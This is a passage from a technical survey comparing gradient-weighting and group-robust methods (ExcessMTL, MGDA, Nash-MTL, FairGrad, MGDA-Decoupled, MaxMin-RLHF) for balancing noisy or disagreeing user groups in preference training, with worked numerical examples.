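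The ExcessMTL experiments did not include a search over other fixed weights like the one Xin and colleagues ran for translation. A developer who already knows which task has bad labels could give it a small fixed weight, which might work as well as ExcessMTL. The experiments are therefore strongest as evidence against weighting by loss, and as evidence that an algorithm can find the noisy task without being told.

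Clean validation labels did not solve the problem. He et al. set aside 20% of the Office-Home training data as a clean validation set and tested MOML, which applies MGDA's weighting rule to validation data instead of training data. MOML did worse than MGDA at low noise and only slightly better at high noise. Evaluating on clean data can show that the model performs badly on product photographs, but the training labels for those photographs are still wrong, so giving them more weight cannot correct the model's errors. The same could happen if a developer carefully surveyed a dissatisfied user group and then raised the weight on that group's old, careless comparisons.

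### Where the estimate can go wrong

ExcessMTL estimates how much a task can still improve relative to a nearby local minimum, and a better solution may lie elsewhere. In the GradNorm experiment on faces, the network learned to always give the most common answer for glasses and head pose. A task stuck like that can have a very small gradient, and ExcessMTL would then treat it as nearly finished. The method could neglect a user group for the same reason if the model had got stuck giving that group's members the same bland answer to everything.

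The estimate also picks up gradient noise. At a task's optimum, the average gradient is zero, but the gradients on small batches are not, and squaring them prevents them from canceling out. If these random gradients keep a constant size, the estimate shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$. The weights depend exponentially on the sum of these estimates, which keeps growing, so a noisy task can slowly gain weight even after the model has reached that task's optimum. Under Group DRO, the exponent grows much faster, in proportion to the number of steps. In the MultiMNIST test, the estimated excess risks did approach zero for both tasks.

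Large networks can memorise random labels. The training loss then keeps falling, so the noisy task never appears fully learned. In every experiment with a large network, He and colleagues used weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, to prevent this. A language model could memorise a few hundred contradictory comparisons from a small group just as easily. A trainer would therefore need similar regularisation or would have to measure excess risk on new comparisons.

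Excess risk in log loss can also understate how much a group would gain. Suppose one group's labels match its members' real taste 80% of the time and another's only 60%, because its annotators were hurried. The lowest achievable losses are 0.500 and 0.673. At the start of DPO training, the excess risks are 0.193 and 0.020, so the hurried group's weight is based on an excess risk about a tenth of the other's. Yet its labels are still right more often than not, and with enough data a model could learn to give members of both groups the answer they prefer. Similarly, in MultiMNIST the correct digit remains the most common label even with 80% noise, and a perfect predictor would score 100% on the clean test.

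### Random labels and divided groups

Injected noise only partly resembles disagreement between people. The experimenters knew the correct digit and drew each error independently. When people's preferences differ, there is often no correct label, because, as *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) points out, some questions depend on people's own beliefs and experience.

A group that looks noisy may consist of subgroups that nobody has labelled. Suppose 60% of a group always want concise answers and 40% always want detailed ones. The group's floor is 0.673 and its starting excess risk is 0.020, the same as for the hurried annotators, so ExcessMTL would give it very little weight. If the developer splits the group in two and tells the model which part a user belongs to, both floors fall to zero and each part starts with an excess risk of 0.693. The choice of group boundaries,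 which comes before the choice of balancing method, can therefore change a group's starting excess risk about 35-fold.

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) tested real judgements for signs of random rating and of camps with incompatible tastes. Ten professional designers, in two panels of five, compared AI-generated designs on nine criteria such as typography and colour harmony. The study measured how similarly the designers ranked the images, how large the majorities were, and how often majority preferences ran in a circle. Such circles can arise even if every designer is consistent. For example, if three designers rank three images ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

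On every criterion, at least two of the three measures ruled out purely random rating. Typography and spatial accuracy had about twice as much shared signal as colour harmony. These results are good evidence against treating the disagreement as noise, but weaker evidence about whether the designers form camps, because two camps with exactly opposite tastes need not produce any circles. A more direct test would check whether the same designers agree with each other from one prompt to the next. The data allow this because each designer in a panel judged every prompt, although five people are very few for finding subgroups.

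*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes a similar split for reward modelling. It attributes some of the variance in ratings to artefacts, where a person's answer changes with time, wording or the order of the options, and the rest to consistent differences between people. It suggests giving less weight to unreliable annotators. This protects the model from careless labels, but if one group's annotators had less time or worse instructions, it would also reduce that group's influence for reasons unrelated to its preferences.

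### Measuring a group's floor

The most direct way to estimate a floor is to have several people judge the same comparisons. *TripScore* (2025), a paper on travel planning, assumes that each question has one true answer, that annotators find it with probability $r$, and that their errors are spread evenly over the other options. With two options, two annotators then agree with probability

$$A=r^2+(1-r)^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

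If annotators agree on 74.5% of comparisons, $r$ is 0.85 and the floor is about 0.42. But a group in which 85% of members firmly prefer one answer and 15% firmly prefer the other would also agree 74.5% of the time. Telling the two cases apart requires asking the same people the same questions more than once, as Saravanan and colleagues propose.

With few annotators per comparison, the estimated loss floor is too low. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) studies this bias for emotion labels. To see how large the bias can be, suppose 80% of a group prefer one of two answers, so the true floor is 0.50. If two people judge each comparison, they agree 68% of the time, and those comparisons look perfectly predictable. Averaging the apparent uncertainty over all comparisons gives an estimated floor of 0.22. A trainer who believed this estimate would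 think the loss for a fully trained group could still fall by 0.28, and would keep prioritizing that group.

The floor also depends on which responses people compare. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) reports a test in which fifteen listeners compared commercial speech systems. When the researchers split the listeners into random halves, the majority votes of the two halves agreed 53% of the time, barely above chance. On a dataset with more audible flaws, agreement was 81%. A user group's preferences may likewise seem impossible to predict because the developer showed its members pairs of nearly identical answers.

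A developer can also train a model on one group alone and see how low its loss gets. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) runs a separate optimisation for each data source to find its minimum loss. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) does this for groups of patients who have had different medical tests. It trains several kinds of model on part of a group's data, chooses the best on a second part and measures its loss on a third, repeating this with different splits. It then subtracts a margin for uncertainty, because an estimate that is too high would make a neglected group seem to have already reached its minimum loss. Group DRO's update uses each group's loss minus this lowered estimate. An error common to all groups' estimates would not matter, because it cancels when the weights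 are rescaled.

In a simulation by Konti and colleagues with known floors, the largest of four groups had only uninformative tests. Its floor was 1.01, and a model that ignored the tests would have a loss of 1.10. The smallest group, with 100 training patients, had the best tests and a floor of 0.15. Group DRO left the smallest group 0.51 above its floor and the largest only 0.02 above. Subtracting the floors reduced the largest shortfall to 0.39. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) also shows, in simulations, Group DRO moving towards the noisier groups as the difference in noise grows. But when Konti and colleagues cut the smallest group to 30 patients and enlarged the largest to 20,000, the two methods did about equally well (0.67 and 0.65). The smallest group then had both the highest loss and the largest shortfall, so both methods favoured it.

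Results on real patients depend heavily on the estimated floors. On heart-disease data from four hospitals, the largest shortfall was 0.276 with the floors subtracted and 0.197 under plain Group DRO. Konti and colleagues attribute this to unreliable floors. For a Swiss hospital with 123 patients, the uncertainty margin lowered the estimate from 0.238 to 0.076, which made the hospital look much further from its best than it probably was. But these shortfalls were themselves calculated from the doubtful floors. By highest raw loss, the method that subtracted floors did better, at 0.558 against 0.589. Without a reliable floor, a developer may be unable to tell which method served the worst-off group better.

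A model trained on one group alone can also be too low a standard. In Shaham and colleagues' translation experiments, the largest model did far worse on Hindi when trained only on Hindi than when trained on other languages as well. A developer who treated the Hindi-only model as the best attainable would have concluded that the shared model had no room to improve on Hindi.

Learning curves help with this because they project beyond the data a group has now. Suppose a group's loss on new comparisons is 0.650 after training on 500 comparisons, 0.600 after 2,000 and 0.575 after 8,000. The second fourfold increase in data reduces the loss half as much as the first, which fits the curve Chen, Johansson and Sontag recommend, with a floor of 0.55. At 8,000 comparisons the group is within 0.025 of that floor, so extra weight can help it little. Three points are weak evidence for such a projection,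 though.

Research on preference data has begun to separate reducible from irreducible error, but has not yet used the distinction to balance user groups. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) treats the lowest error that any preference function could reach on the test data as irreducible, and the rest as reducible. In *TASTE*, a small model trained on the designers' judgements predicted 61.1% of pairwise choices, and Zhu and colleagues put the ceiling for a single rater at 74.1%. If that ceiling also applied to models, a better model could close only a third of the gap between 61.1% and a perfect score. However, a model could exceed the ceiling, because a good model of average taste can agree with the majority more often than any one person does.

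*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used HelpSteer3, a public set of comparisons between model responses, to test whether strong judgements are more reliable. When the other annotators expressed strong preferences, one more annotator agreed with them 3.65 percentage points more often than when they expressed weak ones. The paper notes that this could reflect either a larger difference in quality between the responses or less noise. The distinction matters to a developer setting weights, but it can be hard to make, since hurried annotators with strong tastes could produce the same labels as careful annotators who barely care which answer they get.

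If a group is too small for any of these measurements, capping its weight is probably safer than relying on an estimated floor. A cap of, say, three times the group's share of the data gives a neglected group a real chance to improve and limits the harm to other groups if its labels are noise.

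## Nash-MTL, FairGrad and MGDA-Decoupled: dividing each training step fairly

Several methods account for how each training step affects each group, which a cap on a group's weight does not. They compute a separate gradient for every task or group, then combine the gradients into a step that meets some definition of fairness. The step is still a weighted sum of the gradients, but the weights depend mainly on the gradients' lengths and the angles between them. This can stop several groups that agree from overriding one that doesn't. However, most of these methods measure fairness by progress per step, so a group that can hardly progress gets a very large weight.

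### MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad

Suppose a training step changes the shared parameters by $-\eta d$, where $d$ is a direction and $\eta$ is a small step size. The loss of task $i$ then falls by about $\eta\,g_i^\top d$, where $g_i$ is the task's gradient, so $g_i^\top d$ measures the task's progress. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) adapted to deep networks, looks for the step that most improves the least-improved task:

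$$\max_{\lVert d\rVert\le 1}\;\min_i\; g_i^\top d$$

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, show that the same direction solves an easier problem, which is to find the shortest weighted average of the gradients:

$$\min_{w}\;\Big\lVert\sum_i w_i g_i\Big\rVert\qquad\text{with } w_i\ge 0,\;\;\sum_i w_i=1$$

The second form explains why MGDA favours tasks with small gradients, because putting most of the weight on the shortest gradients makes the average short. If two gradients are at right angles, their weights are inversely proportional to their squared lengths. If their lengths are 0.05 and 0.30, the task with the shorter gradient gets a weight of $0.09/(0.0025+0.09)$, or 0.973.

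A task's gradient can be small because the task is nearly learned or because its labels are mostly noise. At a task's minimum the gradient is zero, so MGDA stops there even if every other task could still improve. One user group with completely random labels could therefore block all training, as it could under Group DRO. The reference model already has the lowest possible loss for that group, so the group's expected gradient is zero and MGDA with exact gradients would never take a first step. With small-batch gradients, the model would move, but mostly in directions set by noise.

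PCGrad, from *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), changes two tasks' gradients only when their inner product is negative, removing from each the part that opposes the other. CAGrad, from Liu and colleagues, maximises the smallest progress on any task, but only among directions within a distance $c\lVert g_0\rVert$ of the average gradient $g_0$. At $c=0$ it is ordinary training on the average loss, and as $c$ grows it approaches MGDA. For any $c$ below 1, it converges to a point where the gradient of the average loss is zero, so it still optimises the utilitarian objective but takes different steps.

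These methods behave differently when groups want opposite things. In the earlier example with answers A and B, the two groups' gradients always point in exactly opposite directions, so MGDA stops immediately. With two tasks, PCGrad also stops wherever the gradients are opposed, as Kurin and colleagues prove. If $p$, the model's probability for "A is better", starts at 0.6, both methods leave it there, while CAGrad moves it to 0.5. Every value of $p$ is Pareto optimal here, so stopping at 0.6 doesn't violate any guarantee, but it makes any bias in the reference model towards one group permanent.

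### Nash-MTL: bargaining over the step

*Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) takes its definition of fairness from game theory. In a bargaining problem, players choose one of several agreements, and each player gets a fallback if they fail to agree. In Nash-MTL, the players are the tasks, and the possible agreements are all steps up to a given length. Each task's utility is its progress. The fallback is to leave the parameters unchanged, which gives every task zero utility.

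The mathematician John Nash showed that four conditions single out one agreement:

- No other agreement is better for one player without being worse for another.
- The order of the players makes no difference.
- Removing options that the players would not have chosen makes no difference.
- Rescaling a player's utility, or adding a constant to it, makes no difference.

The agreement that meets all four is the one the Nash rule selects. Taking logarithms turns the rule's product of gains into a sum, so Nash-MTL looks for

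$$\max_{d}\;\sum_i\log\big(g_i^\top d\big)$$

The solution takes three steps:

1. Lengthening a step that helps every task raises every term, so the best step has the maximum length.
2. At the best step, the gradient of this sum, $\sum_i g_i/(g_i^\top d)$, must point along $d$. Otherwise, turning $d$ slightly would increase the sum.
3. Up to a scaling factor, $d$ is therefore $\sum_i w_i g_i$ with $w_i=1/(g_i^\top d)$. This step assumes that no task's gradient is a combination of the others.

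A task's weight is thus the reciprocal of its progress. Substituting the formula for $d$ gives a system of equations for the weights:

$$w_i\sum_j w_j\,g_i^\top g_j=1\quad\text{for every } i$$

If all the gradients are at right angles to each other, the solution is $w_i=1/\lVert g_i\rVert$, which scales every gradient to the same length before they are added. With two tasks, the weighted gradients have equal length at any angle, unless they point in exactly opposite directions. With more tasks, a task's weight rises if the other tasks' gradients conflict with its own and falls if they point in a similar direction.

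Suppose five user groups have gradients of length 1. Four of the gradients are identical, and the fifth is at an angle of 120° to them. With steps of length 1, the groups progress as follows:

| Rule | Each of the four groups | Fifth group |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.97 | −0.28 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| MGDA | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Equal weights make the fifth group worse off at every step, which these methods are meant to prevent. MGDA's step would be the same whether the majority were one group or forty. Nash-MTL takes the number of groups into account, so its result depends on where the developer draws the group boundaries. If the developer merged the four groups into one, Nash-MTL would also give 0.50 to each side. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) uses a generalisation that multiplies each logarithm by a chosen bargaining weight. Giving the merged group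 a weight of 0.8 and the other group 0.2 would restore the original result.

The condition about rescaling is the hardest to justify for user groups. Navon and colleagues call it the only unnatural condition in multi-task learning, but defend it because it keeps the task with the largest gradient from dominating. That makes sense when one loss is in metres and another in degrees. DPO losses for different user groups share the same units, so a shorter gradient may reflect real differences between groups, such as less consistent labels, and Nash-MTL discards this information.

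In the experiments by Navon and colleagues, much of the benefit came from ignoring the scale of the losses. They trained one network to predict 11 properties of molecules and compared its errors with those of separate networks. On average, the errors were 178% higher with a plain sum of the losses, 78% higher with a sum of their logarithms, and 62% higher with Nash-MTL. Taking logarithms achieved most of the improvement without computing a separate gradient for each task, but it distributed the benefit less evenly. The error on the molecules' dipole moment was 0.309 with logarithms, compared with 0.106 with the plain sum and 0.102 with Nash-MTL.

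Nash-MTL also did well when training a simulated robot arm on ten tasks. Its success rate was 91%, compared with 49% for an ordinary shared model and 90% for separate models. A later reproduction reached only 80%, with a standard error of 13 points. Computing the weights at every step made training more than five times slower than training the ordinary shared model. Updating them only every 100 steps removed nearly all of this slowdown and still gave a success rate of 87%.

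### FairGrad: choosing how much to favour slow tasks

Ban and Ji (2024), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Multi-Task Learning*, turn the definition of fairness into a setting that the developer can choose. Their method, FairGrad, borrows a formula from communication networks, where engineers use it to divide limited transmission capacity between users. It treats each task's progress like a user's transmission rate and maximises

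$$\sum_i\frac{(g_i^\top d)^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}$$

over steps of limited length that make no task worse. The number $\alpha$, which is unrelated to GradNorm's $\alpha$, determines how strongly the method favours tasks that make little progress:

- At $\alpha=0$, the formula is the sum of all tasks' progress, so FairGrad maximises total progress.
- As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the formula becomes a sum of logarithms (apart from a constant), which gives the Nash solution.
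- At $\alpha=2$, it is $-\sum_i 1/(g_i^\top d)$. In a network, the reciprocal of a transmission rate is the time needed to send a file, so this version minimises total delay.
- As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the smallest progress dominates the sum and FairGrad approaches maximin.

The derivation is the same as for Nash-MTL, except that the weights are $w_i=(g_i^\top d)^{-\alpha}$. If one task makes half as much progress as another, it gets twice the weight at $\alpha=1$, four times at $\alpha=2$ and 1,024 times at $\alpha=10$. When the gradients are at right angles, the weights are proportional to $\lVert g_i\rVert^{-2\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. The exponent is 0 at $\alpha=0$ (equal weights) and −1 at $\alpha=1$ (Nash-MTL), and it approaches −2, its value under MGDA, as $\alpha$ grows.

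Ban and Ji tested several values of $\alpha$ on the indoor scenes of NYUv2. The last column of the table gives the average change in performance relative to separate models, where negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Overlap of labelled regions | Depth error | Angle error of surface normals | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 38.30 | 0.675 | 25.01° | |
| Equal weights | 39.29 | 0.549 | 28.15° | +5.59% |
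| FairGrad, $\alpha=1$ | 40.64 | 0.567 | 25.18° | −2.79% |
| FairGrad, $\alpha=2$ | 38.80 | 0.557 | 24.55° | −4.96% |
| FairGrad, $\alpha=5$ | 34.05 | 0.585 | 24.40° | −3.03% |
| FairGrad, $\alpha=10$ | 31.45 | 0.595 | 24.80° | −1.00% |
| MGDA | 30.47 | 0.607 | 24.88° | +1.38% |

Equal weights gave poor results on surface normals, and a moderate $\alpha$ corrected this with little harm to the other tasks. Raising $\alpha$ from 2 to 5 improved the angle error by only 0.15° but reduced the overlap by 4.75 points. Raising it from 5 to 10 made all three measures worse, including the one for surface normals. At $\alpha=10$ the results were close to MGDA's, as the theory predicts.

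The average change covers nine measures, five of them for surface normals, so it is biased towards higher values of $\alpha$. Averaging within each task first gives −5.7%, −6.7%, −3.4% and −1.2% for the four values of $\alpha$. An $\alpha$ of 2 is still best, but 1 now does better than 5.

Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes with only two tasks, labelling and depth, shows the same pattern. As $\alpha$ rose from 1 to 2, 5 and 10, the overlap of labelled regions fell from 75.9 to 74.1, 67.3 and 62.8, while the relative depth error went from 33.1 to 29.9, 30.0 and 28.1. For the same four values of $\alpha$, performance was on average 6.7%, 3.9%, 6.9% and 10.5% worse than with separate models.

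These tests are better evidence about the effect of $\alpha$ than about whether FairGrad beats fixed weights. Ban and Ji tuned $\alpha$ in steps of 0.1 for their main results but compared FairGrad with a plain, untuned sum of the losses. On the 40 face attributes of CelebA, FairGrad performed 0.4% worse on average than separate models, compared with 4.2% worse for the plain sum and 1.5% worse for random weights. Kurin and colleagues had earlier found, on the same dataset, that the methods they tested had no clear advantage over a plain sum with ordinary regularisation.

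### Fair steps can lead to an unfair result

All of these rules divide progress within a training step, which is different from applying the same welfare rules to the groups' final satisfaction. Nash-MTL and FairGrad don't use the level of a group's loss, so a well-served group and a badly served one get the same weight if their gradients are alike.

Suppose two groups both start at the usual DPO loss of 0.693. The first group's labels are 66% consistent, so its loss can't fall below about 0.64. The second group's labels are 98% consistent, so its floor is about 0.10. Their gradients stay at right angles throughout training, so neither group's progress interferes with the other's. MGDA lowers both losses by the same amount at every step, so when the first group reaches its floor, the second is also at 0.64, and MGDA stops. Training with equal weights would eventually bring both groups to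 their floors.

A single step from later in such a run shows how the rules compare. One objective is stuck at a loss of 0.65 with a gradient of length 0.05, and the other has a loss of 0.30 and a gradient of length 0.30. The gradients are again at right angles. A step of length 1 can make progress of at most 0.05 on the stuck objective and at most 0.30 on the other.

| Rule | Stuck objective's share of the weight | Progress of the stuck objective | Progress of the other objective |
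|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.500 | 0.008 | 0.296 |
| CAGrad, $c=0.4$ | 0.774 | 0.025 | 0.260 |
| Nash-MTL, or FairGrad with $\alpha=1$ | 0.857 | 0.035 | 0.212 |
| FairGrad, $\alpha=2$ | 0.916 | 0.044 | 0.145 |
| FairGrad, $\alpha=10$ | 0.963 | 0.049 | 0.067 |
| MGDA | 0.973 | 0.049 | 0.049 |

Replacing Nash-MTL with MGDA increases the stuck objective's progress by 0.014 and reduces the other's by 0.163. The gap in the other objective's progress widens as the stuck objective nears its floor. If the stuck objective's gradient shrinks to 0.005, the other's progress remains 0.212 under Nash-MTL but drops to 0.005 under MGDA. With two groups, a stuck group reduces the other's possible progress per step by at most about 29% under Nash-MTL. Losing that progress is still wasteful, because the stuck group's gradient on a small batch is mostly noise, and Nash-MTL scales it to the same length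 as the other group's.

The convergence proof for Nash-MTL also requires a step size that shrinks as the largest weight grows, so one group that can barely progress would slow down training for everyone. Navon and colleagues avoided this slowdown by using ordinary step sizes in their experiments, but the proof doesn't strictly apply to those experiments.

### MGDA-Decoupled

Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-DECOUPLED*, bring the level of the loss back in. They want to protect objectives that are hard to optimise or matter mainly to a minority, which they argue fixed weights can neglect. Making all gradients the same length removes MGDA's bias towards small gradients, but it treats finished and unfinished objectives alike. Their method instead divides each gradient by its loss when it computes the coefficients:

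$$\min_{c}\;\Big\lVert\sum_i c_i\,\frac{g_i}{L_i}\Big\rVert\qquad\text{with } c_i\ge 0,\;\;\sum_i c_i=1$$

It then applies the coefficients to the original gradients, so the step is $\sum_i c_i g_i$. An objective with a high loss and a small gradient gets a large coefficient. The justification is a standard estimate of the distance to an objective's optimum, $(L_i-L_i^*)/\lVert g_i\rVert$, where $L_i^*$ is the lowest attainable loss. Vári-Kakas and colleagues assume $L_i^*$ is close to zero, which simplifies the estimate to $L_i/\lVert g_i\rVert$.

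In the toy problem, this assumption holds exactly. Two losses share an optimum where both are zero, but one is much steeper. MGDA-Decoupled reaches the optimum in 265 steps, the version with equal gradient lengths in 319, Group DRO in 823 and equal weights in 1,201. Plain MGDA gets stuck once it has minimised the steeper loss.

Vári-Kakas and colleagues also trained two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-0.5B, on UltraFeedback, which rates answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. For each objective, they built a separate set of comparisons from the pairs of answers with different ratings. They trained on all four with DPO, then had GPT-4o compare the models' answers with the best-rated answers in the dataset. The table gives the net win rates for Gemma, meaning the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses:

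| Criterion | Before training | Equal weights | MGDA-Decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 4.7 | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| Honesty | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Helpfulness | 17.7 | 19.1 | 19.4 |
| Truthfulness | 11.3 | 11.9 | 12.2 |
| Overall quality | 13.8 | 14.8 | 16.0 |

For Gemma, the paper reports that MGDA-Decoupled scored 2.3 points higher overall than the model before training, the only statistically significant overall gain. Its advantage over equal weights was only about 1.2 points overall and 0.3 to 0.7 on each objective. These margins are too narrow to show much, since even the 1.4-point gain in helpfulness from equal weights was not significant. For Qwen, MGDA-Decoupled led equal weights by 0.7 points overall and by 0.3 to 1.4 on each objective, and the version with equal gradient lengths did slightly better on three of the four.

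UltraFeedback is also a weak test of how well a method handles conflicting objectives. Vári-Kakas and colleagues point out that its four sets of comparisons overlap heavily, and that the strong penalty they used for moving away from the reference model makes the gradients more alike. Tsoi and Dönmez had found that helpfulness conflicted with each of the other three objectives on fewer than a fifth of the pairs.

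The assumption about the lowest attainable loss causes trouble when an objective is stuck. In the example with losses of 0.65 and 0.30 and gradient lengths of 0.05 and 0.30, the estimated distances are $0.65/0.05=13$ and $0.30/0.30=1$. For gradients at right angles, the coefficients are proportional to the squares of these distances, so the stuck objective gets

$$c_1=\frac{13^2}{13^2+1^2}\approx 0.994$$

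For steps of length 1, the stuck objective's progress is 0.050 and the other's is 0.011. MGDA gave both objectives the same progress, but under MGDA-Decoupled the objective that can still improve makes less than a quarter as much progress as the stuck one, and about 1/28 of what it would make under equal weights. Whenever the gradients are at right angles, MGDA-Decoupled makes each objective's progress proportional to the square of its loss, no matter how much of that loss is irreducible.

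If the stuck objective's floor is 0.64 and the other's is 0.10, the correct formula gives distances of $0.01/0.05=0.2$ and $0.20/0.30=0.67$. The stuck objective's coefficient then falls from 0.994 to 0.083. A developer would need reliable estimates of the floors to make this correction.

Vári-Kakas and colleagues argue that a higher loss indicates an objective further from convergence in their setting, because every objective uses the same DPO loss. Sharing a loss function gives the objectives the same units and starting point, but the lowest loss each can reach may still differ. Their method suits objectives that differ mainly in how far training has progressed. In a related experiment, Ban and Ji divided each gradient by the square root of its loss before applying MGDA. On the street scenes, this reduced MGDA's average drop in performance relative to separate models from 44.1% to 9.9%.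 Both tasks could still improve, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when one has reached its lowest possible loss.

### Keeping the chosen weights, or accepting temporary losses

Two other methods from 2026 make it harder for one stuck objective to block progress on the rest. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, apply CAGrad to a weighted sum of the groups' or objectives' DPO losses, using weights the developer chooses. They also cap each objective's weight in CAGrad's correction at its chosen weight. They prove that, with a suitable step size, the gradient of the weighted sum is zero at any point where the method settles. The correction therefore affects the path training takes, but a stuck objective can't permanently override the developer's weights.

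If one objective's gradient is exactly zero, the method drops the correction and takes an ordinary weighted step, whereas MGDA would stop. The cap does not always limit an objective's influence. In the example with the stuck objective, CAGrad's correction consists entirely of that objective's gradient, so capping its weight at 0.5 changes nothing once the method rescales the correction to its previous length. The stuck objective's influence on each step is limited instead by $c$, which the researchers set between 0.4 and 0.8 depending on the model.

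Chen, Li and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, where the better summary was also the longer one in 60% of the comparisons. With unequal weights, two earlier methods generally improved the objective with the larger weight and worsened the other, while the new method improved both quality and concision. Results on safety were more mixed. With equal weights for helpfulness and harmlessness, the new method was compared with two competing methods on each of four models. A language model judge rated the new method's answers better in 47% to 71% of cases, with the figure below 50% in three of the eight comparisons.

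Pareto-Lenient Consensus, which Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, propose, lets an objective get worse for a while if the others gain enough. They argue that methods requiring every step to help everyone can get trapped at a poor compromise when a better model lies beyond a temporary loss. Their method uses reinforcement learning, in which each objective has an advantage $A^k$ that measures how much better or worse than expected a choice of word turned out. If $A^k$ is negative but the weighted advantage of the other objectives, $S$, is positive, the method multiplies $A^k$ by

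$$2\sigma(-S/\tau)$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature. This factor is 1 when the others gain nothing and approaches 0 as their gain grows.

Tan and colleagues compared their method with one that applies MGDA to gradients of equal length. They trained Llama-3.1-8B for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a language model scored the answers. Their method averaged 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness, compared with 5.18 and 8.87 for the other method. The higher scores on both objectives are consistent with the argument that strict rules can stop training at a poor compromise.

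However, the factor depends only on how much the other objectives gain, not on how much this one loses. Suppose two equally weighted objectives have advantages of 0.2 and −0.5, and $\tau$ is 0.05, one of the better settings in the paper's tests. The factor is then 0.036, which raises the combined advantage from −0.15 to 0.09. Training therefore encourages a choice in which one objective loses more than twice what the other gains.

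With user groups, nothing ensures that the loss is temporary. Tan and colleagues prove that their method converges, but the proof assumes that the others' gain from ignoring an objection eventually disappears, and they acknowledge that leniency could remain active for a long time. When two groups want opposite answers, that gain may never disappear, and a small group could keep losing until training ends.

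## MaxMin-RLHF and Group Robust Preference Optimization: training for the worst-off group

A method that lets one group lose so that others can gain does not limit how badly that group ends up. MaxMin-RLHF and Group Robust Preference Optimization, both from 2024, instead apply the maximin rule, which concentrates training on whichever group the model currently serves worst. Both methods can help a group that ordinary training has neglected. But if members of the worst-off group disagree with each other, most of the training may go to a group that can gain almost nothing from it.

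### What a single reward does to a minority

When a developer pools comparisons from several groups, the reward model learns a weighted average of their preferences. Suppose 20% of the comparisons come from a minority that picks answer A 90% of the time, and the rest from a majority that picks A 20% of the time. People then pick A in 34% of the pooled comparisons, which is 14 points from the majority's rate and 56 points from the minority's. More data would only make the estimate of 34% more precise.

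Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turn this into a lower bound. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. If $\phi^*$ holds the weights that fit the pooled data and $\phi_u^*$ holds those that fit group $u$ alone, then

$$\lVert\phi^*-\phi_u^*\rVert\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the comparisons and $D$ is the maximum length of a feature vector. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between their preferences (0.7 in the example). With more groups, $\epsilon$ is how much further group $u$ is from some other group than the remaining groups are, so the bound applies only to a group that is an outlier in this sense.

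The mismatch grows as a group becomes more distinctive or its share shrinks. If two groups supply 95% and 5% of the data, the bound is 19 times as high for the smaller one. A second theorem extends the result from the reward to the trained language model and gives a lower bound on the group's regret. Its proof appears to drop a square in the last step, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact formula. Both results concern a single reward that does not depend on the user's group. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* likewise attributes the harm minorities suffer to the averaging itself.

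Chakraborty and colleagues also measured the effect by having GPT-4 play two kinds of user. One wanted answers that a primary-school pupil could understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could. With equal numbers of each, a single reward model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was twice as large, the figures were 73% and 49%, and when it was ten times as large, they were 72% and 42%. Most of the drop for the second group had therefore already occurred at a ratio of two to one. At 42%, the reward model does worse than a coin flip for the minority, so training a language model on it would tend to push answers away from what that group prefers.

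### How pooling can hide a compromise

Averaging can also conceal an answer that everyone would accept. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give an example with two equally large parties and three answers:

| Answer | Reward to party 1 | Reward to party 2 | Lower reward | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

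The two parties have opposite preferences on every pair of answers, so the pooled comparisons split 50–50. A single reward model would rate all three answers equally, and the developer could pick A or C by chance, either of which would give one party nothing. If the developer keeps the party labels and learns a separate reward for each party, both the maximin rule and the Nash rule select B.

The utilitarian rule would still score all the answers equally, because the parties' rewards for each answer add up to 1. Keeping the labels reveals the compromise, but the developer also needs a rule that ranks it higher. Zhong and colleagues consider only models that always give the same answer to a prompt, but a coin flip between A and C would also give each party 1/2 on average.

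Pooling can also rank B last when maximin would still choose it. This would happen if B were worth only 0.4 to each party, because the Bradley-Terry model implies that people would then prefer B to A, and B to C, about 48% of the time. If everyone always picked the answer they liked better, as in Brodkey and colleagues' extreme case, the pooled comparisons would tie even if B were worth 0.9 to both parties, and party labels alone would not help.

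### Learning a reward for each group

MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate reward model for each group, even when nobody has recorded who belongs to which. It needs to know which comparisons came from the same person, and the developer has to choose the number of groups. It then uses a form of expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each person to the reward model that makes their recorded choices most likely.
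2. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons from the people assigned to it.

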